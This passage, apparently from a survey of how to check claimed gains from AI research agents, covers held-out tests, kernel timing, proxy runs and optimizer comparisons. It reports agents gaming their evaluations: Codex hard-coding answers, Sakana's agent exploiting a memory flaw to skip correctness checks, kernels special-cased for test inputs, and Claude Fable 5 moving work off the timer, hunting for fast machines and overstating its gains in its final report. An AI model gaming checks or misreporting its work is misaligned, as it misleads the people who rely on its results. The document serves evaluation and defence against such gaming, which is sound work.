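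The claim determines how different the held-out data should be from the training data. In a pilot study for *JAMS* (2026), a coding agent was supposed to improve a procedure for getting decisions out of a language model. For one household-control task, it instead wrote a set of fixed rules that solved 96.9% of held-out cases without using the model. None of those rules applied on a new benchmark. The held-out cases had the same structure as the training cases, so they could not reveal the problem.

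Even a gain made without cheating can shrink on later data. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes agents that improved a flight prediction program, tuning it on data from 2006. Over 446 runs that followed the rules, the average gain was 0.0280 on held-out flights from 2006 and 0.0092 on flights from 2007. In 33 of those runs, the new program was worse than the original on the 2007 flights.

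### An agent that memorised the answers

A good score can also come from memorising the test rather than from luck. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, ran an autoresearch loop on an app that checks whether people have memorised the Quran correctly. The program gets an error-filled speech-recognition transcript and has to identify the verses, split the transcript between them, and reject recordings that aren't recitations. Its score is the sum of the three error rates, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2.0.

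Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5, each had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. The first study had no held-out data. Both agents invented the same general method, and after 13 experiments Codex was only modestly ahead. Claude then stopped and refused to add special cases. Codex kept going, and its final programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers. One of them matched a particular garbled transcript to its correct verse. The scoring program made this easy by printing the right answer after each mistake, and the instructions didn't forbid hard-coding answers.

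For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues kept 107 of the 258 recordings as a held-out test, told both agents about it, stopped printing the answers and isolated the runs from each other. Codex no longer wrote any verse numbers into its code. These are the average error scores:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, all recordings visible | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, training recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
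| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Held-out recordings, without rejection errors | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The elevenfold lead from the first study was gone. Codex's held-out average was worse than Claude's, but only because one of its programs failed to reject a recording without recitation. The test had only two such recordings, so that mistake added 0.5 to the program's score. On the main job of finding and splitting verses, Codex's method worked better than Claude's on new recordings, even though Codex had memorised answers when it could. Askarbekuly and colleagues had not expected Codex to do better.

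Three runs per agent on one task are weak evidence of how either agent tends to behave. They also can't show which of the four changes stopped the memorising. The isolation was necessary, though, because in an early attempt at the second study, a Codex run read old logs and a Claude run's unfinished solution through shared version-control files. Claude runs also twice saved notes addressed to future runs.

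### Gains in a model that never changed

Selection can create apparent gains even when nobody picks a winning program. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines claims that a language model can learn to solve new problems by training on its own answers. A common measure, the expansion rate, takes the problems the model failed on every attempt before training and counts how many it solves at least once afterwards.

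Xu and colleagues applied this measure to Qwen3-8B without training it. The model failed all of its first 128 attempts at each of 25 competition maths problems, then solved seven of them when given another 128 attempts at each, an expansion rate of 28%. This is the winner's curse in reverse, because the measure selects problems on which the model may have been unlucky. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% on a problem has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and then a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128 attempts.

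Counting only problems with two or more successes excluded all seven, which had one success each, but it did not eliminate false expansion. The study contained 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 110 before-and-after comparisons. Across all of them, the stricter measure still showed an expansion rate of 5.8%, higher than the 4.8% one self-trained model had scored. The null, or the result when nothing has changed, is itself noisy, and Xu and colleagues found that even four evaluations of the untrained model were too few to estimate it reliably.

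The researchers replaced the threshold with a statistical test for each problem, using all 1,408 attempts by the untrained model as the baseline. This test found no improvement in any of the 11 evaluations of the untrained model. Training on answers from a stronger model improved 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model had rarely or never solved, while self-training improved none to two. On the ten problems the untrained model had never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive. Self-training therefore helped little on the hardest problems here, but the training was short and used only one model.

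### Measuring the winner again

Running the winning recipe again removes the part of the overestimate that comes from luck. Once the recipe is fixed, the noise in new runs is independent of the noise that helped it win, so the average of the new runs is an unbiased estimate, whether the recipe was the best of 16 or of 16,000.

In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent edited its own software. A first test with eight seeds per task was too noisy, so a new test used 48 fresh seeds per task, with its rules fixed in advance. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its attempts and the original 41.6%, a difference of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2).

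For this to work, the new average has to replace the winning score, since averaging the two would bring back some of the luck. The old version also needs fresh runs, because an unlucky baseline makes every change look good. The agent can have only one attempt at the check. If it submits 16 useless recipes, each with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 56% chance that at least one passes. The agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval went further and repeated nearly identical runs until one scored well.

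The new runs must also replace anything the agent could have fitted its program to, including the test questions. Changing the seed leaves those questions the same, so a program that had memorised 41 answers would do just as well on a thousand new seeds. Only new recordings can expose the memorisation.

Remeasuring the chosen recipe doesn't improve the choice. If the agent picked a poor recipe because of a lucky score, fresh runs will show how poor it is, but the agent may have already rejected a better one.

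A good result also applies only to the recipe, not to the agent that found it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates the winner's score from the performance to expect from repeating the whole search.

A winning recipe's gain may come less from its idea than from the particular program that implemented it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write new programs for ideas that had already won on data-classification tasks. The winning programs beat the new ones by 0.38 points under one way of writing the code and by 0.45 under another. The intervals only just excluded zero, and in one analysis the advantage almost vanished when they left out a single task, so the effect may be small. But a claimed gain of half a point could come entirely from one lucky implementation.

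## When is a measured speedup in code real?

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a small program that a GPU runs in thousands of parallel copies to carry out an operation such as multiplying two matrices. Training a language model mostly consists of running such kernels over and over. Few researchers write their own, because PyTorch, a standard software library for machine learning, comes with kernels for common operations. (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs.)

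Sakana claimed that its agent's kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch on common operations, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company's technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gave much lower typical figures. The median speedup over all 250 tasks tested was 1.34. On 186 of those tasks the agent's kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch, and the median speedup among them was 1.52. However, operations such as multiplying by a diagonal matrix showed speedups of 50 or more.

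Users of the social network X soon reran the code. One found that a supposed 150-fold speedup was really a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a reposted TechCrunch story. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), another user traced the false result to a memory exploit the agent had discovered in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the check for correct answers.

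Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common trick in which the new kernel does nothing but still passes the correctness check. The evaluation code runs PyTorch's version first, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. When the evaluation code then checks the new kernel's output, it reads the same memory and gets PyTorch's answer. Repeating the timing a thousand times wouldn't expose the trick, because the kernel would be fast on every run.

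Sakana had already caught the agent reusing PyTorch's results in early tests and discarded those results, but it missed other exploits. It apologised, tightened its evaluation code and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, said the system had "cheated" and the true gain was probably closer to 10–100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, an excerpt from Nikkei Asia.

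In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a newer version of the agent on 200 of the original tasks (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they left out tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had passed the old checks with fake speedups of 50x to 120x.

### How to time a kernel

A sound procedure has to rule out both honest timing mistakes and kernels that skip the work:

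1. Use the same GPU for the old and new code, with the same software and settings. Two GPUs of the same model can differ in speed by a few per cent.

2. Run each kernel a few times before starting the clock. The first runs are often slower, because the GPU has not yet settled at its normal speed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, use three warm-up runs and then average ten timed ones. Warm-up runs can also leave data in the cache, the GPU's small, fast memory. If real users will start with an empty cache, the evaluator should empty it before each timed run.

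3. Wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock, which programmers call synchronisation. The main processor hands a kernel to the GPU and moves on immediately, so a careless timer measures only the handover. A kernel can also do its work in a second queue that the timer isn't watching.

4. Give the kernel enough work. Starting a kernel takes a few microseconds, and dozens of the original KernelBench tasks took hardly longer than that. Stanford's lab enlarged them so that each takes between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

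5. Alternate between old and new code. GPUs slow down as they heat up, and in one test described below, the first training run in each batch was about 1% faster than the next three. If the new code always went first, it would look 1% better for this reason alone.

6. Change the inputs between runs, and don't let the code predict them. Otherwise a kernel can save its first answer and return it every time.

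7. Compare the output with that of a slow, trusted program, after overwriting any old answers in memory. The two will differ slightly because of rounding, so the evaluator has to allow some error. The allowance can hide cheating if the right answers are all close to zero, because a kernel that returns zeros will pass. METR found this and similar flaws in 43 of KernelBench's tasks.

The last check needs no timing. A GPU can do only so many operations per second and move only so many bytes to and from memory, so every task has a minimum time:

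minimum time = the larger of (operations / peak operations per second) and (bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

Stanford's lab works out the minimum time for multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100. The task takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion, and the GPU can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes at least 0.03 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, either it is not doing the whole calculation or the timer is wrong. Real kernels rarely get close to the limit, so even a time just above it is worth checking.

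The limit can't catch every cheat. If a good kernel takes three times the minimum time, one that skips half the work will still look possible. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, therefore also gave an AI reviewer a description of the work each kernel had to do. Without these checks, their tests of Nvidia's kernel-writing agents would have overstated the speedups by a factor of up to 1.9.

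An evaluator can test the measurement procedure by comparing the old code with itself. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 32 complete programs and measured "speedups" from 0.923 to 1.017, with a median of 0.999. With that much noise, a single reading of 1.02 is no evidence of a gain, but 1.25 is hard to explain by noise.

### KernelBench-Verified

In KernelBench, the source of Sakana's tasks, a language model must replace PyTorch code with a faster kernel. The benchmark has 100 tasks with one operation each, 100 with a chain of operations and 50 with complete models. Zhang and colleagues tested seven language models on it under stricter rules in May 2026 and published the results in July. Each language model had five independent tries per task, and the fastest correct kernel counted.

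One change Zhang and colleagues made was to turn on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline. This mode, available on recent Nvidia GPUs, rounds numbers slightly and multiplies matrices in special circuits, up to eight times as fast. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but the standard KernelBench comparison leaves it off, so a kernel that merely uses the faster circuits looks like a big improvement.

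The other main change was to the correctness check. KernelBench draws its test inputs from numbers between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues also tested each kernel on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and rejected any that gave wrong answers on any version.

Testing with negative numbers exposed a flawed kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. If the input had the exact dimensions used in the standard test, the kernel returned it unchanged, which is correct only when no number is negative. The standard test reported a 374-fold speedup. Trying other dimensions would not have exposed the flaw, because the kernel did the calculation properly for those.

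Checking the result against the GPU's memory bandwidth would also have exposed the false speedup. The input contains 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each, so reading them and writing the result moves about 13 billion bytes. The H200 GPUs in this test can move 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so a kernel that does all the work needs at least 2.7 milliseconds. A real 374-fold speedup would therefore require PyTorch to take at least a second, but Stanford's lab lists about 7 milliseconds for the ReLU task on the slower H100.

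GPT-5.5 also wrote a kernel that failed because of a numerical error rather than cheating. It calculated a variance by subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers, a well-known way to lose precision. The kernel was accurate on inputs between 0 and 1 but wrong on inputs three times as large.

GPT-5.5 had the best average speedup under the standard rules, at 1.43. It was still the best under the new rules, but its average fell to 0.88, so its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch on a geometric average. No model averaged above 1 under the new rules at any of the three difficulty levels.

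The change of baseline contributed more to the drop than cheating did. On chains of operations, turning on TF32 in the baseline lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. The extra inputs had a clearer effect on single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and turning on TF32 then lowered it to 0.90. A PyTorch user who never turns on TF32 would see much of the original gain, but could get most of it more easily by adding the one line of code that turns on TF32.

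A set of kernels with an average speedup below 1 can still be useful. GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, and an engineer can use those and keep PyTorch for the rest. One kernel for GELU, another simple operation, was 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch's version and passed every test. PyTorch ran seven separate kernels, each reading its input from memory and writing its result back. GPT-5.5 fused them into one kernel that read and wrote the data once.

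Fusion saves less when matrix multiplication takes most of the time. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with BF16, a shorter number format in which matrix multiplication takes half as long, so moving data takes a larger share of the time. Although PyTorch already uses the fast circuits for BF16, GPT-5.5 still averaged a speedup of 1.63 on chains of operations.

The 0.88 therefore covers only one number format and kernels that the models wrote in a single step, without being able to run, time and revise them as an agent would. Zhang and colleagues expect such feedback to help, but they warn that an agent told which hidden test it failed could learn to get around that test.

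### Gains that disappear in another configuration

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write kernels for scientific simulation and cryptography on an Apple GPU. In each round, a model revised the current best kernel and got feedback on the new version's speed and accuracy. The loop kept the new version only if it scored better than the current best. Gallego then tested the final kernel on a held-out configuration, such as a new problem size or a different cryptographic setting. The models had been instructed to write code that works for any configuration.

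The loop produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting code on the measured configurations. Of these, 37 were also faster on the held-out one, and 16 (30%) were not, or gave wrong answers. Gallego read the code of all 16 and found that 11 were gamed, three overfit and two benign. These are examples of each:

| Task | Model | Speedup when measured | Speedup on held-out configuration | Verdict |
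|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step in a cryptographic proof | Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Gamed |
| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | Gamed |
| Proof that values appear in a table | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong answers | Gamed |
| Sorting numbers into buckets | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | Overfit |
| 3D wave simulation | Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 | Benign |

A gamed kernel treats the measured configurations specially. Opus 4.7's proof kernel had a fast path for d = 2, described in its own notes as "the benchmark case". The held-out configuration had d = 3 and fell through to untuned code. An overfit kernel has no such shortcut, but its method suits only the measured data. The bucket-sorting kernel was fast when the numbers were spread evenly and lost its advantage when many fell into the same few buckets. In the benign cases, the improvement was real, but the held-out configuration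 left little room for a speedup. The original wave simulation, for example, was already running at 97% of the hardware limit on the held-out size.

No prompt asked the models to cheat, and Gallego doesn't need to assume that they meant to. In one case counted as gamed, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine, which doubled its speed in the measured mode but cut it to a third in the other. The other mode never came up in the model's ten rounds of reasoning, so one could just as well call this overfitting. The loop rewarded only speed in the measured configurations, so the rest of the code could get worse unnoticed.

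The held-out test was also easier to pass than it should have been. Three task descriptions had accidentally named the held-out configuration, and four winning kernels contained a special branch for it. Gallego counted these kernels as successes. When he removed the hints and repeated the search, the special branches disappeared, and in one case the held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68.

Whether a specialised kernel is a problem depends on the claim. If a company always runs one configuration, a kernel tuned for it saves the full measured time, provided the answers are right. The claimed speedup is false when someone presents the kernel as a general replacement for the old code.

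### A real record inside an inflated one

The same program can contain both gaming and real progress. Fulcrum, which ran the image-recognition speedrun described earlier (reaching 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection), audited its results in detail. Claude Fable 5 started from Hiverge's record-holding code and had five runs. It cut training time by 22.0%, as measured by the task's own timer.

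Fulcrum then removed the changes that were gaming from the best run's program and ran the rest 200 times. The average time was 1.828 seconds, compared with 1.978 for Hiverge's code. The real gain was (1.978 − 1.828)/1.978 = 7.6%, a speedup of 1.08×.

The audit identified three sources of false gain:

- Fable moved work off the clock. Its program prepared all the training pictures, including the random changes that make each pass through the data different, before the timer started. The timer had included this work for the original code.
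- It looked for faster machines. The test ran on rented computers that varied in speed, so Fable submitted the same program repeatedly, hoping to land on a fast one.
- It let the GPU cool. The program slept for 60 seconds before each timed run, which saved about 9 milliseconds.

The first two had the larger effects:

| What the timing includes | Seconds | Apparent cut in time |
|---|---|---|
| Fable's program, with all the work timed | 1.828 | 7.6% |
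| The same, with preparation off the clock | 1.766 | 10.7% |
| The same, on selected fast machines | 1.726 | 12.7% |

This still falls short of 22.0%. Another run probably explains part of the gap. It used a second GPU on a task meant for one and recorded 1.14 seconds. The agents' timer also differed from the audit's and measured each program only 4 to 16 times. On that timer, Hiverge's code took about 2.17 seconds. Comparing this old time with the audited new time of 1.828 seconds would give a gain of 15.7%, about twice the real one, even without any cheating.

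Fable's own account was also unreliable. In one run, it found no useful improvement and mostly searched for fast machines. Its final report nevertheless described an improvement from 12 seconds to 1.88. Fable credited the gain partly to a compact network and a better optimizer, but both were already in the code it had been given. The run actually started at about 2.17 seconds, and the 12-second figure appears nowhere else in its records.

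Fable seemed to recognise some of the difference. It used "genuine" only for changes to the method or the kernels, never for the cooling or the machine hunting, though it apparently considered preparing pictures early fair. The gaming often began after Fable had declared its work finished and the software had prompted it to keep improving, so a rule that made agents use their whole budget may have encouraged the gaming.

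The remaining 7.6% was a real record. Fable trained first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on 28 by 28, and finally on the full 32 by 32. The early steps took much less compute, which more than made up for the slightly longer training that the smaller images required. The technique is common in contests with larger images, but nobody had used it in the public record-setting programs for CIFAR-10. Four of Fable's five runs found some form of it.

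Fable looked no better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when judged only by the task's timer. Those two models showed gains of 22.9% and 23.4% over the older program they started from. Most of that gain came from shortening a training schedule that Fulcrum had padded so that the starting code would reliably reach 94%.

### Agents that beat expert code

Several reports from 2026 say that agents now write faster kernels than human experts do. Readers can apply the same checks to these claims, starting with the baseline.

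In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three kernels for large language models. Humans redirected the search when it stalled but did not write or edit the kernels. The kernels ran 93, 181 and 1,101 times as fast as plain PyTorch. The first kernel was also compared with FlashInfer, a specialist library. It ran 1.97 times as fast on the researchers' own machine and 1.71 times as fast in the official evaluation of a contest at the MLSys 2026 conference. The 1.71 figure is the best supported, because FlashInfer is a strong baseline and the researchers did not do the timing.

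An early version of that kernel appeared to be more than 1,000 times faster than PyTorch. The benchmark kept its inputs at the same memory addresses, so the agent wrote a kernel that checked the address and returned a saved answer. Luo and colleagues banned such caching and other shortcuts that depended on the test data.

The 1,101-fold speedup has a legitimate explanation, though it sounds just as suspicious. That kernel scores the tokens in a text and selects the 2,048 best. In 69 of the 128 test cases, no text had more than 2,048 tokens, so the kernel selected every token and skipped the scoring. This shortcut gives the right answer for any scores, whereas GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel skipped its work by assuming something about the test inputs that could be false. The gain still depends on how often real texts are that short. In the cases with longer texts, the speedup over PyTorch was 107-fold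 to 756-fold.

In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a correct kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as an existing one without looking at its code, and gave them little other guidance. The researchers mainly used Claude Fable 5.1 and compared each result with the fastest correct kernel they tested from human-maintained libraries. The agents' kernels were faster on eight of ten operations, with average speedups of 1.14 to 2.34 times. They were clearly slower on one, the forward pass of FlashAttention-4, where they ran at 0.77 times the speed of the library's kernel.

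These results hold up fairly well. Chen and colleagues timed every kernel themselves on the same type of GPU and emptied the cache before each measurement. One attention kernel took 1,166 microseconds by the agent's measurement and 1,321 in the retest, but the expert version took 1,676, so the speedup was still 1.27. On the four operations they studied most closely, all 12 of Fable 5.1's programs passed the correctness tests, but on the other seven, four of 26 failed. They point out that passing a limited set of tests doesn't prove that a kernel is right for every input.

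The main restriction is that each of these kernels handles only one input size. On the four closely studied operations, Fable 5.1's single-size kernels averaged 1.18 times the speed of the best existing kernels chosen for comparison. When Chen and colleagues asked for code that covered every size in the benchmark, the average fell to 0.71 times. Gallego counted this kind of specialisation as gaming, but here it is part of the stated task, so the speedup is real. However, it doesn't show that the agent can replace a general library.

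A kernel's share of a program's runtime also limits how much a faster kernel can speed up the whole program. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by timing complete scientific programs on ordinary processors. Agents had eight hours per program and could test their changes on a few public inputs. A separate verifier then rebuilt the final version and ran it on private inputs, many of them larger than the public ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at least doubled the speed of 23 of the 32 programs, and its geometric mean speedup across all 32 was 3.83x.

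The baseline was the working program supplied with each task, so these numbers don't show that the agent beat an expert's best effort. Better settings for building and running the programs weren't the main source of the gains. When Liu and colleagues gave the original code improved settings, Sonnet 5.5's average time saving fell only from 67.4% to 66.3%. For a single program, however, settings can decide the result. One version of GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, ran at 0.29 to 2.12 times the baseline speed depending on its settings, with no change to its source code.

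## Do gains found in a few hours last in longer runs and larger models?

Liu and colleagues timed complete programs, so their speedups apply to real workloads. Agents that improve language model training rarely test their changes on complete training runs. They usually use proxy runs, which are short or small experiments meant to predict the result of a longer or larger one.

Agents test changes in short runs because full runs take far more compute. Karpathy's nanochat takes about two hours on eight GPUs to train a model that matches GPT-2, so 700 full runs would use about 11,300 GPU-hours. Autoresearch runs take five minutes on one GPU, so 700 of them use 58 GPU-hours.

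A proxy run can guide a search if it ranks changes in roughly the right order, even if it doesn't predict the size of each gain. But a claim such as "11% less training time" is about the size of the gain in a full-scale run, and five-minute runs can't measure that.

### What short runs reward

Short runs favour changes that help a model learn quickly at the start, which is why halving the model's depth helped so much in Zanolini and Le's runs of only 20 training steps. That result is not a good reason to halve the depth in a run of 20,000 steps.

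Short runs also hide problems that appear later. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on autoresearch that gives each program ten minutes of training. In that time, the starting program processes about 400 million of the 631 million tokens in the training data. In an hour at the same speed, it would go through the data nearly four times. A ten-minute run therefore couldn't show the benefit of a change that keeps a model from memorising repeated text.

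The best hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts, can also change with scale. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that for AdamW, the standard optimizer, the best learning rate, warm-up (a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start), batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) depend on the size of the model or the amount of data. An agent looking for quick gains is likely to adjust these settings.

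*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent's work designing an image-recognition model over ten weeks and about 100 experiments. When the researchers moved the agent to a harder dataset, they told it to retune the training recipe. They still list among its failings that it carried small-scale decisions into larger problems. Its final design did well on small benchmarks but fell short of the state of the art on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset.

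A proxy score can fail even when the run is long enough. The agents in *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), which fine-tuned a model with 30 billion parameters, raised an internal test score to record highs without improving the external score it was supposed to predict. The goal of the next round was to find changes that could lower the internal score while raising the external one. This correction is sensible, but it means the external score is also used to select changes.

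### Two loss curves that cross

Suppose that after t hours of training, the old method reaches a loss of 3.00 + 0.60/√t and the new method reaches 3.10 + 0.40/√t. The new method learns faster at first but levels off at a higher loss. The speedup therefore depends on the length of the run:

| Length of run | Loss, old method | Loss, new method | Time the old method needs to match it | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
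| 1 hour | 3.60 | 3.50 | 1.44 hours | 1.44 |
| 4 hours | 3.30 | 3.30 | 4 hours | 1.00 |
| 16 hours | 3.15 | 3.20 | 9 hours | 0.56 |

An agent that tests changes in one-hour runs would keep the new method and report a speedup of 1.44. Someone who used it for 16 hours would get a worse model than with the old method. The new method's loss never falls below 3.10, which the old method reaches in 36 hours.

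Each row has to be a separate run, not a reading taken partway through a 16-hour run, because training code usually lowers the learning rate towards the end, and the loss drops faster as it does. A method that keeps the learning rate high for longer can have a higher loss halfway through and still finish with a lower one. Such schedules were among the winning changes in Prime Intellect's speedrun study. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate falls, and they recommend comparing only finished runs.

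### Getting there sooner and getting further

The agent's own search has a time limit as well, and a lead early in the search can vanish by the end. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, measured this. They gave five agents series of related problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the formula behind some data, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier problems, while another copy started every problem afresh. Qin and colleagues later scored all the solutions on hidden data and compared the best that each copy had produced so far. The table shows the lead of the copy with memory, on a 100-point scale:

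| Agent | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.4 | 9.5 | 3.5 | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.3 | 19.8 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.9 | 1.6 | −6.2 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.7 | 21.3 | 24.6 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.6 | 26.1 | 13.2 | 1.7 |
| Average | 24.0 | 15.7 | 6.5 | 1.2 |

A test stopped after a quarter of the time would have shown a 24-point lead for agents with memory. At the deadline, the lead was 1.2 points, and three of the five agents did slightly worse with memory than without.

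Much of the early lead comes from scoring agents as zero until they have a valid solution. Agents without memory took between 8.5 and 18.7 minutes on average to produce one, so at 7.5 minutes they often had none. Agents with memory took between 6.1 and 9.5 minutes on average. When Qin and colleagues instead measured time from each copy's first valid solution, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a clear advantage, of 6.6 points.

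All five agents therefore reached a working solution sooner with memory, but only one got much further with it. Memory is well worth having when the limit is ten minutes per problem, but the copy without it catches up when given more time. In a separate test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one group of problems, the final advantage from memory shrank as the limit rose from 15 to 30 to 60 minutes. Most of the study's comparisons rest on a single pair of runs each, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for any one agent.

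RE-Bench's agents led people after two hours but trailed them after 32, so their faster early progress did not lead to better final results. Some systems are faster and also get further. Gao and colleagues' team of agents reached a target loss in about half as many experiments as autoresearch. When both systems then continued from the agent team's best program, the team found seven more improvements, while autoresearch found none in 100 experiments. This is evidence that the team can get further, although starting from its own program may have helped it.

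Models differ in when they make progress. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 tasks with time limits of two to 12 hours. One model scored 84% on a measure of early progress but only 17% on a measure of how much of the remaining possible improvement it achieved later. The model whose best score was highest got about 53% on both measures.

### The speedrun after a day and at the end

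Prime Intellect's study of the NanoGPT speedrun gives two records for most models, one after 24 hours and one from the end of the run. These are the eight best final records, and all eight passed the check on eight seeds. A lower step count is better. Kimi K3 appears twice because it ran in two kinds of agent software.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours (rank) | Final steps (rank) | Steps saved after the first day | Length of run, days |
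|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 (1) | 2,726 (1) | 284 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 (2) | 2,920 (2) | 125 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3,125 (5) | 2,930 (3) | 195 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 (6) | 2,974 (4) | 161 | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 (10) | 3,018 (5) | 162 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 (joint 7) | 3,042 (6) | 118 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 (3) | 3,058 (7) | 42 | 3.4 |
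| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 (4) | 3,105 (8) | 15 | 2.0 |

Fable 5 and Opus 5 kept the top two places, but the order below them changed a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro fell from third to seventh and Opus 4.8 rose from tenth to fifth. Sol Pro's run was slightly longer than Opus 4.8's, so run length doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 overtook it. Differences in run length complicate other comparisons, because Sonnet 5 dropped four places but ran for only two days, and GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Sol Pro but had almost twice as much time.

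Prime Intellect compared each model's runs after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. The table can therefore show that some first-day leaders later slowed down, but not how often slow starters recover.

Chance also affects these comparisons. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Opus 4.8 was 80 steps behind Sol Pro after 24 hours and 40 ahead at the end, but with that much variation between runs, the reversal is only weak evidence about the two models.

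All of these records are for a model with 124 million parameters. Prime Intellect says it is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would scale up or be used in real training.

### Optimizers in larger models

The most careful evidence on model size is about optimizers designed by people. Researchers had claimed their new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet most companies kept using AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

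Weak baselines explained many of the larger claims. Several earlier studies had copied AdamW's settings from OpenAI's recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore be twice as fast as the copied recipe but no faster than AdamW with a well-tuned learning rate.

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer in the same way. They changed one setting at a time, tried a range of values and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until nothing helped any more. They then fitted a curve to AdamW's results,

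L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

where L is the final loss, D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are constants for a given model size. From this curve they worked out how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. The speedup is that number divided by the tokens the other optimizer used.

The fastest optimizers, which include Muon and Soap, beat tuned AdamW by a factor of up to 1.4 on the smallest models but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, their lower loss no longer brought better scores on other tests. Models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15 on ten benchmarks, and those trained with Muon averaged 66.98.

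These speedups are measured in tokens, not hours. Muon and Soap do more arithmetic per step, which takes extra time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that kept this overhead below 10% with good programming, but an overhead of 10% would cancel a 1.1x speedup.

Unlike larger models, longer training increased the speedups of the fastest optimizers for a model of a given size. Muon was best with up to four times the usual 20 or so tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Batch size may also matter. Semenov and colleagues found that other optimizers beat Muon, a result Wen and colleagues attribute mostly to that study's smaller batches.

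### Weak-to-strong training on new tasks and a production model

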